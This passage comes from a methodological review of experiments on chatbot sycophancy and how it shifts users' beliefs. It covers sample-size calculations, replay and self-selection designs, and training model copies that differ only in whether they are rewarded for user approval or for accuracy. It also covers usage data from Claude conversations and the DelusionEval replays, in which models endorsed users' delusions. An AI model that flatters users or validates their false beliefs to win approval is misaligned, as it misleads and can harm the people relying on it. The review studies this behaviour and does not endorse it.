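To compare the effect in a high-trait half with the effect in a low-trait half, the researchers must estimate four averages from groups half as large. The standard error doubles to 4 ÷ √N. If the two effects differ by 0.15, they need

N = (2.8 × 4 ÷ 0.15)² ≈ 5,600.

This is 16 times as many people, because the difference is half as large as the average effect and its standard error is twice as large. Gelman stresses that the size of the difference is an assumption. The table shows how the number of people needed changes with the pattern of effects.

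| Effect on low-trait half | Effect on high-trait half | Difference | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 5,600 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1,400 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 350 |
| 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.60 | 350 |

In the last row, the chatbot makes people like Ruth more sure and people like Daniel less sure by the same amount. The average effect is zero, but 350 people are enough to detect the difference between the two groups. Small experiments can therefore detect a trait that reverses the effect, but will usually miss one that only weakens it.

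With 350 people, the power to detect a difference of 0.15 is about 10 per cent. The few significant results would also be misleading, because only an overestimate can reach significance. Based on Gelman's simulation, they would average more than three times the true value, so a difference of 0.15 would look like 0.5. With 800 people, as in Cheng and colleagues' live chat, power rises to about 18 per cent, which is no worse than usual in psychology. Across the 159 recent studies reviewed in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction*, the median power to detect an interaction of typical size was also 18 per cent.

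The 5,600 people cover only two chatbots, so the design with four groups would need about 11,200. Using everyone's exact humility score instead of dividing people into halves would reduce the number for two groups from 5,600 to about 3,550, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that the effect changes steadily with humility. Also adjusting for starting beliefs would reduce it to about 1,800, if those beliefs correlate at 0.7 with final beliefs.

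Another way to need fewer participants is to have each person talk to several chatbots about different statements, as in the experiment with 30 decisions. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* estimates that a mixed design, which compares some conditions within the same person, increases statistical power by 75 per cent. However, someone who notices the first chatbot flattering her may distrust the second.

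The humility exercise is too weak for this experiment. In the trial of reflective dialogue, a 12-minute conversation raised humility scores by about 0.25 standard deviations. If the chatbot's effect differs by 0.15 between the more and less humble halves of the sample, it changes by roughly 0.09 for each standard deviation of humility, so the exercise would change it by only about 0.02. Detecting that would take more than 200,000 people. Researchers would need a much stronger exercise, or they could change checking instead.

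### Faults that create or hide a difference

Unreliable trait scores make real differences look smaller. If 70 per cent of the variation in humility scores reflects humility and the rest is noise, some people end up in the wrong half of the sample. A true difference of 0.15 then looks like about 0.125, and the experiment needs 8,000 people instead of 5,600. Using a longer questionnaire to make the scores more reliable would probably cost less than recruiting 2,400 more people. *Tutorial: Power Analyses for Interaction Effects* also notes that power depends on reliability, and it introduces an R package, InteractionPoweR, for calculating power.

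When belief is measured in percentage points, people who start near the end of the scale can seem less influenced than they were. Suppose a chatbot's reply multiplies two people's odds that a statement is true by 4. Daniel goes from 60 to 86 per cent sure and Ruth from 90 to 97. He moves 26 points and she moves 7, although the reply influenced both equally. Researchers can choose statements that most people are unsure about and check whether the result holds when they analyse odds instead of points. If it appears on only one scale, they should say so.

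Measuring traits after the chat, as the experiments on personal conflicts did, can also create a false difference between groups. Randomisation can't fix this, because the chatbot may have changed the scores researchers use to group people.

Testing many traits makes a false positive more likely. With 22 independent tests and no real differences, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²², or about 68 per cent. Gelman describes interactions as an escape route for researchers who fail to find a main effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the example of a disappointing result (p = 0.14) that becomes significant after the researcher splits the sample by father's age. It also warns against concluding that two groups differ because the effect is significant in only one of them, a mistake that would have led to a premature conclusion in the Lublin study.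 Researchers should therefore name one trait, one outcome and one analysis before collecting data, and report everything else as exploratory.

### Agreement without flattery

An instruction to be sycophantic usually changes a chatbot's tone as well as its opinions. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. The chatbot either adopted the participant's view and argued for it or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either warm and complimentary or neutral and professional. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7.

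| Tone | Adopted the user's view | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement lowered authenticity when the chatbot was complimentary and raised it when the chatbot was neutral. Averaged over both tones, agreement made almost no difference. An experiment that compared only a flattering, agreeing chatbot with a neutral, balanced one would have found authenticity scores of 3.55 and 3.71, respectively, and missed both effects.

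Participants' comments suggest a reason. One man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was making good points. Among participants whose chatbot both agreed with and complimented them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man".

The result is fragile. The interaction was significant (p = 0.033), but the published standard errors imply that neither difference was significant by itself (p ≈ 0.09 and 0.19). Sun and Wang describe the first as significant. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The paper reports this gap as significant too, but it looks too small for that, given standard errors of 0.11.

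The experiment was also far too small to answer questions about traits. Sun and Wang calculated that 128 people would be enough to detect a "medium" interaction, which in a 2 × 2 design means that the effect of agreement differs by a whole standard deviation between the two tones. They rightly measured trust in AI and familiarity with chatbots before the conversation, but with 224 people they could have detected only very large differences in how much people with different traits were affected.

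Attitudes towards self-driving cars didn't change significantly overall, and people who started at either end of the scale moved least. Sun and Wang also report that the agreeing chatbots "reinforced" people's views in 68 to 73 per cent of cases, compared with 57 to 60 per cent for the balanced ones. However, they counted an unchanged view as reinforced, so someone who started at 7 and stayed there would count even if the chatbot had no influence on her.

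In a study of traits, the simplest way to control for tone is to give every chatbot the same one. Researchers can also vary tone as a second factor and average over it. They wouldn't need more people to test whether humility changes the effect of agreement, but they would to test whether that change depends on tone.

### Checking what the chatbot did

Researchers need to confirm that their chatbots differed only in agreement. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a questionnaire for this with 877 people, who read conversations between a chatbot and another person, "A". Its eight statements cover uncritical agreement (such as "Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement ("Appeared excited to engage with A").

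The table shows ratings from 1 to 5 for two chatbots, one told to agree with and flatter the user and the other told to challenge the user. The human ratings come from the second of the three studies, and GPT-4 rated a larger set of the same kind of conversations.

| Part of the scale | People: sycophantic | People: challenging | GPT-4: sycophantic | GPT-4: challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 4.46 | 2.70 | 4.81 | 2.26 |
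| Obsequiousness | 3.82 | 2.17 | 4.98 | 2.89 |
| Excitement | 3.93 | 3.51 | 4.92 | 2.76 |

The sycophantic instructions raised scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, which complicates any result about trust. People who saw more obsequiousness trusted the chatbot less (r = −0.26), while those who saw more excitement trusted it more (r = 0.24). Uncritical agreement had practically no relation to trust (r = −0.01). An experiment on agreement should therefore aim for chatbots that differ in uncritical agreement but score about the same on the other two.

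Rehani and colleagues conclude that language models can apply the scale as well as people can. All three models they tested easily told the two chatbots apart. But people's excitement ratings for the two chatbots differed by only 0.4 points, while GPT-4's differed by more than 2. GPT-4 may have based its answers to every question on one overall impression. If so, it couldn't reliably confirm that two chatbots had the same tone, and human raters would be safer for that.

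People who didn't take part in the conversations should rate the transcripts, since the scale hasn't been validated on participants' own chats and users often don't notice when a chatbot is agreeing with them. A chatbot also gets the same high agreement score for supporting a correct view as for supporting a mistake, which is another reason to use questions with known answers.

Researchers can test a chatbot on questions with no right answer by comparing its verdicts before and after the user states a preference. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, 30 times each, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80 per cent of the time. They then asked again after stating a preference that opposed the model's verdict. The models reversed their verdicts in 5 to 56 per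 cent of answers. Some reversals may be reasonable, because a user's preference can be a fair reason to change advice about a personal choice.

Software given only a single answer was much worse at recognising these reversals. The best program scored 70 on average, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. An agreeing answer can look like an honest one, so before recruiting participants, researchers should give each chatbot opposite opinions and check whether its answer changes.

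### Replaying the replies

In a live chat, Ruth and Daniel write different messages and receive different answers. Researchers can separate elicitation from moderation by saving the chatbot's replies and showing them to other people.

First, people with low and high humility talk to the same chatbot. The researchers then recruit new participants of both kinds, match them to the earlier users by topic and starting belief, and randomly assign each to read the chatbot's replies to an earlier user with low or high humility. The invented numbers below show how much belief in a false claim increases.

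| Reader | Replies written for less humble users | Replies written for humbler users |
|---|---|---|
| Less humble | 10 points | 6 points |
| Humbler | 8 points | 4 points |

In the live chats, belief would rise by 10 points among less humble users and by 4 among humbler ones. Of this 6-point gap, 4 points would come from differences in the chatbot's replies (elicitation) and 2 from differences in how users respond to the same replies (moderation). Without the replay, the researchers might attribute all 6 points to humble people's better judgement.

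A saved reply may not fit what the new participant would have said. Using only the chatbot's first reply reduces this problem, and one message can be enough to change a belief, as in the experiments on conspiracy theories. The researchers should also compare people who chat live with similar people who read the saved replies. If reading has a much weaker effect, the saved replies leave out something important about the conversation.

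Researchers can also block elicitation during a live chat by using software to turn every opening message into the same neutral question before it reaches the chatbot. This is a variation on the remedy that Dubois and colleagues tested. Any remaining difference would have to come from later messages or from the users themselves.

### Letting some people choose

Random assignment can show how a sycophantic chatbot affects people in general, but not how it affects those who would choose it. *Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) addressed the same problem for partisan news with a preference-incorporating choice and assignment design.

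Researchers asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. After some unrelated tasks, the researchers randomly divided them into two groups. People in one group got one of the three articles at random, and people in the other chose one. Everyone then answered questions about legalising marijuana, which the Fox article opposed and the MSNBC article supported.

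Among people who chose their own article, the opinions of Fox and MSNBC readers differed by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers assigned the articles at random, reading Fox instead of MSNBC moved opinions by only about 0.04 among people who preferred entertainment, and by 0.035 among those who preferred Fox. The effect on people who preferred MSNBC was smaller and not significant. Most of the 0.16 gap therefore came from who chose which article.

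Participants could try unlabeled default, neutral and sycophantic versions of a chatbot, say which they would keep, and then either choose one or be assigned one at random. Researchers could test whether less humble people pick the sycophantic version more often, and whether that version has a larger effect on those who pick it.

People don't always choose what they said they would. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues warn that even random errors in stated preferences make the groups look more alike than they are. Researchers can use the free-choice group to measure how often stated and actual choices differ, then calculate how far these mismatches might distort the result.

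If there are only two chatbots, the researchers don't need to ask about preferences at all. People who would choose the neutral chatbot get it both when they choose freely and when everyone has to use it. Any difference between those two situations must come from the people who would choose the sycophantic one, so

effect on those who choose it = (average with free choice − average when all get neutral) ÷ share who choose it.

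Suppose 55 per cent of users choose the sycophantic chatbot over the neutral one, and average final belief in a falsehood is 50 when everyone gets the neutral chatbot, 54.4 when users choose, and 55.3 when everyone gets the sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot then raises belief by 8 points (4.4 ÷ 0.55) among those who choose it and by 2 points (0.9 ÷ 0.45) among the others. An experiment that only assigned chatbots at random would yield the average effect of 5.3 points, well below the effect on the people who would actually use the sycophantic chatbot. The calculation assumes that being free to choose doesn't itself change how people respond.

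### Changing only the reward

In almost all experiments on users, researchers made chatbots sycophantic by instructing them to be. These experiments show how sycophancy affects users, but not whether an engagement incentive produces it. To isolate the incentive, developers would have to train copies of the same model on the same conversations, for the same number of steps, and change only the reward. They could reward one copy for users' approval, another for accuracy, and a third for both. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update doesn't include this comparison.

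The researchers would then randomly assign new users to the copies without telling them which was which. They could measure how often each copy agrees with false statements and how far its users' beliefs move. If the approval-trained copy agrees more and its users become more confident in false claims, the reward caused both. The researchers can then use the regression from the basic design to test whether humility changes the effect.

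The experiment needs more than one training run for each reward, because two models can turn out differently even with identical rewards. Suppose chance alone makes the rate of agreement vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With one run for each reward, the estimated difference in agreement between two rewards has a standard error of about 7 points, however many users take part. With five runs each, the standard error falls to about 3 points. Training is expensive, so it is realistic to start with small models, although larger ones may respond differently to the same reward.

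The same method could show whether users' traits shape the chatbot. Using the same conversations, researchers would train some copies on approval from people who score high on humility and others on approval from people who score low. They would then give both kinds of copy to new users of both kinds. If the copies trained on less humble raters agree more with everyone, those raters' preferences also affect how the chatbot responds to humbler users. The experiment would show only how a reward changes a model, not whether a company would use that reward or release the resulting model.

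## What can long trials, usage data and simulated users add?

Most experiments on sycophancy last a few minutes, while people may use the same chatbot for years. Longer trials and records of real use fill part of that gap, but they have rarely measured whether users' beliefs become more or less accurate. In a three-week trial, a sycophantic chatbot made people feel better understood than a neutral one did, but not significantly surer of their views. Severe distortions are rare in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, although users give higher ratings to conversations that risk distorting their views. Simulated users are useful for testing chatbots but are poor evidence about people.

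### What a single session misses

A ten-minute experiment can't detect how repeated conversations with a chatbot change a user's beliefs and habits. Suppose one conversation with a flattering chatbot makes Ruth 3 points surer that antibiotics cure flu. Eleven more conversations might add 3 points each, or she might get used to the flattery and stop responding to it. She might also stop asking her pharmacist because the chatbot is quicker.

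Dropout can distort the results of longer studies. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot raises confidence in a false belief by 10 points in 50 people and has no effect on another 50, who find it irritating. The average rise is 5 points. If 20 of the irritated people leave before the final survey, the average rise among the remaining 80 is 6.25 points, and the chatbot looks more persuasive than it is.

### Three weeks of agreement

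In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Each person with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns. They chose from 16 topics about doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that the chatbot's agreement could do harm.

People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, but they didn't become more certain of their own views. They were more certain than people who talked to the challenging chatbot, but not significantly more certain than those who talked to the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with other people.

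The flat certainty scores are only weak evidence that confidence doesn't build up. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, and participants picked a topic each time, so the trial didn't follow one belief through repeated discussion. It also didn't measure whether beliefs were accurate.

The researchers tested whether the effects depended on people's agreeableness, the strength of their social networks or their earlier trust in AI advice. None of these significantly changed the effects on the main outcomes, which were humility, feeling understood by other people, rating oneself above average and preferring AI to people for advice. The beliefs of people who already trusted AI advice could still have changed more than other people's.

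Participants completed the humility questionnaire before and after the trial, and the data are public, so researchers could check whether humbler people responded differently, for example in how certain they felt. If the groups were equal in size, a comparison of the sycophantic and neutral groups would include about 680 people. That sample would give 80 per cent power only if the chatbot's effect changed by at least about 0.21 standard deviations for each standard deviation of humility, so a null result would not rule out smaller differences.

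In the chatbot groups, 15.7 per cent of people didn't complete all 12 sessions, while 10 per cent of the no-chat group missed one of their two surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but the published figures (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36) fit a test of the three chatbot groups only. Comparisons between those groups are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the no-chat group. Participants received a $10 bonus for completing all the sessions, which probably kept dropout low.

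### Four weeks of voice or text

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

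Neither the form of the chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers didn't randomise the amount of use. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't solve this, because someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more as a result. Randomly giving some participants a daily limit would better test whether heavier use causes worse outcomes.

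People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. But they rated their trust at the end of the four weeks, when dependence could already have increased it. The trial didn't vary sycophancy or measure changes in belief, so it can't show whether trusting users are easier to mislead.

### Updates and rollbacks as natural experiments

When a company changes its chatbot for some users before others, researchers can compare the two groups without assigning users to them. The usual method is difference-in-differences. The invented numbers below show average belief in a set of false health claims, on a scale from 0 to 100.

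| Users | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the new version | 40 | 47 | +7 |
| Still on the old version | 38 | 42 | +4 |

The estimated effect of the update is 7 − 4 = 3 points. A study that followed only the switched users would have reported 7 points, although 4 of them may have come from something else, such as misleading news stories during flu season.

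The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups changed at the same rate in earlier months. They also need to follow the same people throughout and make sure that nothing else changes for only one group. If users can choose when to switch, those who like agreement may switch first, and existing differences between the groups will look like an effect of the chatbot.

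A recent change at the French company Mistral shows how hard these conditions are to meet. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several chatbots the same political questions every day. Mistral began moving accounts to a new interface on 14 September and moved the researchers' account about two weeks later. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions then became almost three times as long, and its average confidence rating fell from 4.05 to 2.92.

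Accounts that hadn't yet moved to the new interface could have served as a comparison group. But Mistral didn't say which model the new interface used, so a difference between the groups could have come from the model, the interface or both. Most users saw little more than a renamed option.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examined how conversations on WildChat, a chatbot platform, changed after several GPT updates. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, the range of concepts fell faster after updates in all six versions of the analysis, but the result was statistically significant in only two. The researchers compared each user with their own earlier conversations and adjusted for time. However, they counted updates by date and didn't compare users who switched to the new version with users who kept the old one. They also measured the variety of concepts, which can fall without a person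 believing anything false.

A rollback provides a second test, because any effect of the update on the chatbot's answers should disappear when the old version returns. Beliefs may not change back so quickly, since in the conspiracy experiments an eight-minute conversation still had an effect two months later. The GPT-4o rollback would also have been difficult to use as a test, because the update changed several things at once and lasted only a few days.

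To learn whether humility matters, researchers would have to measure it before the update and then repeat the calculation separately for humbler and less humble users. Companies rarely give them enough notice to do this. One solution is to survey a large panel of chatbot users every month, so that beliefs and traits are already on record when the next update arrives.

### What a developer could learn from a held-out group

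When a developer releases a new version of a chatbot, it can randomly keep a small share of users on the old one for several months and compare them with everyone else. This would show whether a more agreeable version changes how often people return, what they ask about and how firmly they state their opinions. With users' consent, the developer could also survey their beliefs and traits. A large service would easily have the thousands of participants needed to compare the effect in humbler and less humble people.

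*AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (2024) describes a simpler experiment of this kind at Microsoft. The company randomly split all traffic to a support bot for its developers between an older version and one based on GPT, partly to see how often users still needed an engineer. It appears to have assigned a version separately for each session, which works for a login problem, but a study of belief would have to keep each person on the same version for months.

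Outsiders can't run such an experiment on a commercial chatbot, because they don't control which version each user gets and can't see the conversations. They could build their own chatbot on the same model, but people wouldn't bring their existing habits and stored memories to it. A developer has the access but may care more about return visits than accuracy, so it would help if outside researchers chose in advance which outcomes to measure. It would be hard to justify keeping people on a version the developer already knew was harmful.

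### What real conversations with Claude show

Usage data can show how often something happens outside an experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

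| What the ratings found | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs of an action that didn't fit the user's values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% | 5,000 |

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software. When beliefs were at risk, the chatbot most often validated what the user already thought, and it rarely invented things outright.

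These rates are uncertain because the events are rare. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but with only four levels, that allows many disagreements between "moderate" and "severe". If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up 0.05 per cent of all conversations, or two-thirds of the rate for beliefs. The rates could also be too low, because the filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and most people who act on a false belief don't come back to tell the chatbot.

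Anthropic, which published the study, says AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The study counted possible harms but not benefits, so it doesn't test that claim.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, and in those where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many of them expressed regret.

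This fits the idea that approval can reward a chatbot for misleading people, but nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users also chose when to rate, and they rated whole conversations rather than the misleading replies.

The researchers therefore tested the kind of scoring model that developers use in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the model scored highest. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much. Anthropic had trained the scoring model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it didn't give disempowering replies higher scores even though users seemed to prefer them.

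In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers couldn't tell whether the new models caused the rise because there was no comparison group that kept using the older ones. The increase continued for months instead of happening all at once, and more users were disclosing personal difficulties, so the mix of users leaving ratings may have changed.

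The study's closest measure of a user trait is "authority projection", such as telling Claude "you know better than me". Distorted beliefs and regretted actions were more common in these conversations. But the same model rated both the user's deference and the harm from the same transcript, so one rating could have influenced the other. A single conversation also can't show whether someone is generally credulous or just going through a difficult period.

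### Giving old conversations to new chatbots

Usage data mix the chatbot's behaviour with that of its users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by replaying real conversations to different models. It used 677 conversation histories, 589 of them unique, from 18 users who had reported delusions and psychological harm. Most of these users were also in the delusional chat logs.

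Each history contains up to 20 messages. The tested model receives the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. Another model checks the reply for a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then discard the reply and repeat the test at the user's next message in the original conversation. Every model therefore responds to the same user messages, so differences between models can't come from elicitation or selection.

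The table shows how often replies contained the delusional behaviour that the researchers were looking for.

| Who wrote the replies | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

GPT-4o did much better the second time because the researchers had picked conversations in which the original replies were bad, so almost any new attempt would look like an improvement. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's second attempt, and the difference is still large.

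Longer chat histories made some behaviours worse, which a safety test based on single messages would miss. With 350 more earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Some of this effect could occur because a longer history contains more bad replies to imitate. After allowing for that, 100 more messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 points but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

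The method can't show how the users would have reacted to different replies. If GPT-5.4 challenges a delusion, the next message in the transcript is still the one the user wrote after GPT-4o agreed. The user might instead have calmed down, argued or left for another chatbot. The percentages also don't describe ordinary conversations, since the histories come from 18 people who were harmed.

### Can a model play the user?

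Unlike a recorded user, a simulated user can respond to a chatbot's new reply. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had language models play both sides of 23,400 conversations. They gave each simulated user either one of 13 characteristics, such as extraversion or trust in AI, or none. The assistant was neutral, sycophantic or prosocial. The prosocial assistant encouraged independence and contact with other people.

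The outcome was how often users treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking "What do you think?" Nine of the 13 user characteristics raised this rate. Attachment anxiety, a fear of losing close relationships, had the largest effect at 13.4 percentage points, while trust in AI had no significant effect. The assistant's style barely changed how users treated it, although sycophantic instructions made the assistant present itself as having a mind more often. These results don't measure belief in false claims, and the characteristics don't include intellectual humility or credulity.

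Some results seem to come from the written descriptions rather than the traits. Simulated users with little experience of AI and those with extensive experience both attributed a mind to the assistant more often than the baseline user did. Mentioning AI in the description may have been enough to cause this. The results also changed with the model that played the user, so the researchers treat them as hypotheses to test on people.

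In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) simulated 20 students who chat, quarrel and sometimes consult a chatbot when stressed. They compared six chatbot styles, including affirming, blaming and solution-oriented, with having no chatbot. After 50 simulated days, the affirming chatbot left students less self-reliant and more dependent on AI in all ten classrooms.

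The rules partly guarantee the first result. Confiding in a friend adds 0.02 to a student's self-reliance, making up after a quarrel adds 0.06, and keeping a worry to oneself adds 0.03, so self-reliance can never fall without a chatbot. After a student consults the chatbot, a second language model decides how the student's scores change. The affirming chatbot seemed to reduce stress slightly, but this effect reversed when the researchers made those changes smaller. Tamai and Dan state that their numbers don't measure effects on people.

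Simulations like these can still test chatbots, for example by showing whether a chatbot agrees more with messages written in a trusting style, even if no trusting person wrote them. But a simulated user has a trait only because a model was instructed to show it. A model told to be humble imitates humble people based on its training, with no belief of its own at stake. If the common view of humble people is wrong, the simulation will probably repeat the mistake.

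Researchers could check a simulation by testing whether it predicts the results of an experiment that weren't used to build it. The experiment with 30 decisions would have been a good test, because most experts wrongly expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further towards their initial choice. If a simulation had correctly predicted the opposite, researchers could trust it more on similar questions, but they would still need to check it separately against real people's humility scores before using it to study humility.
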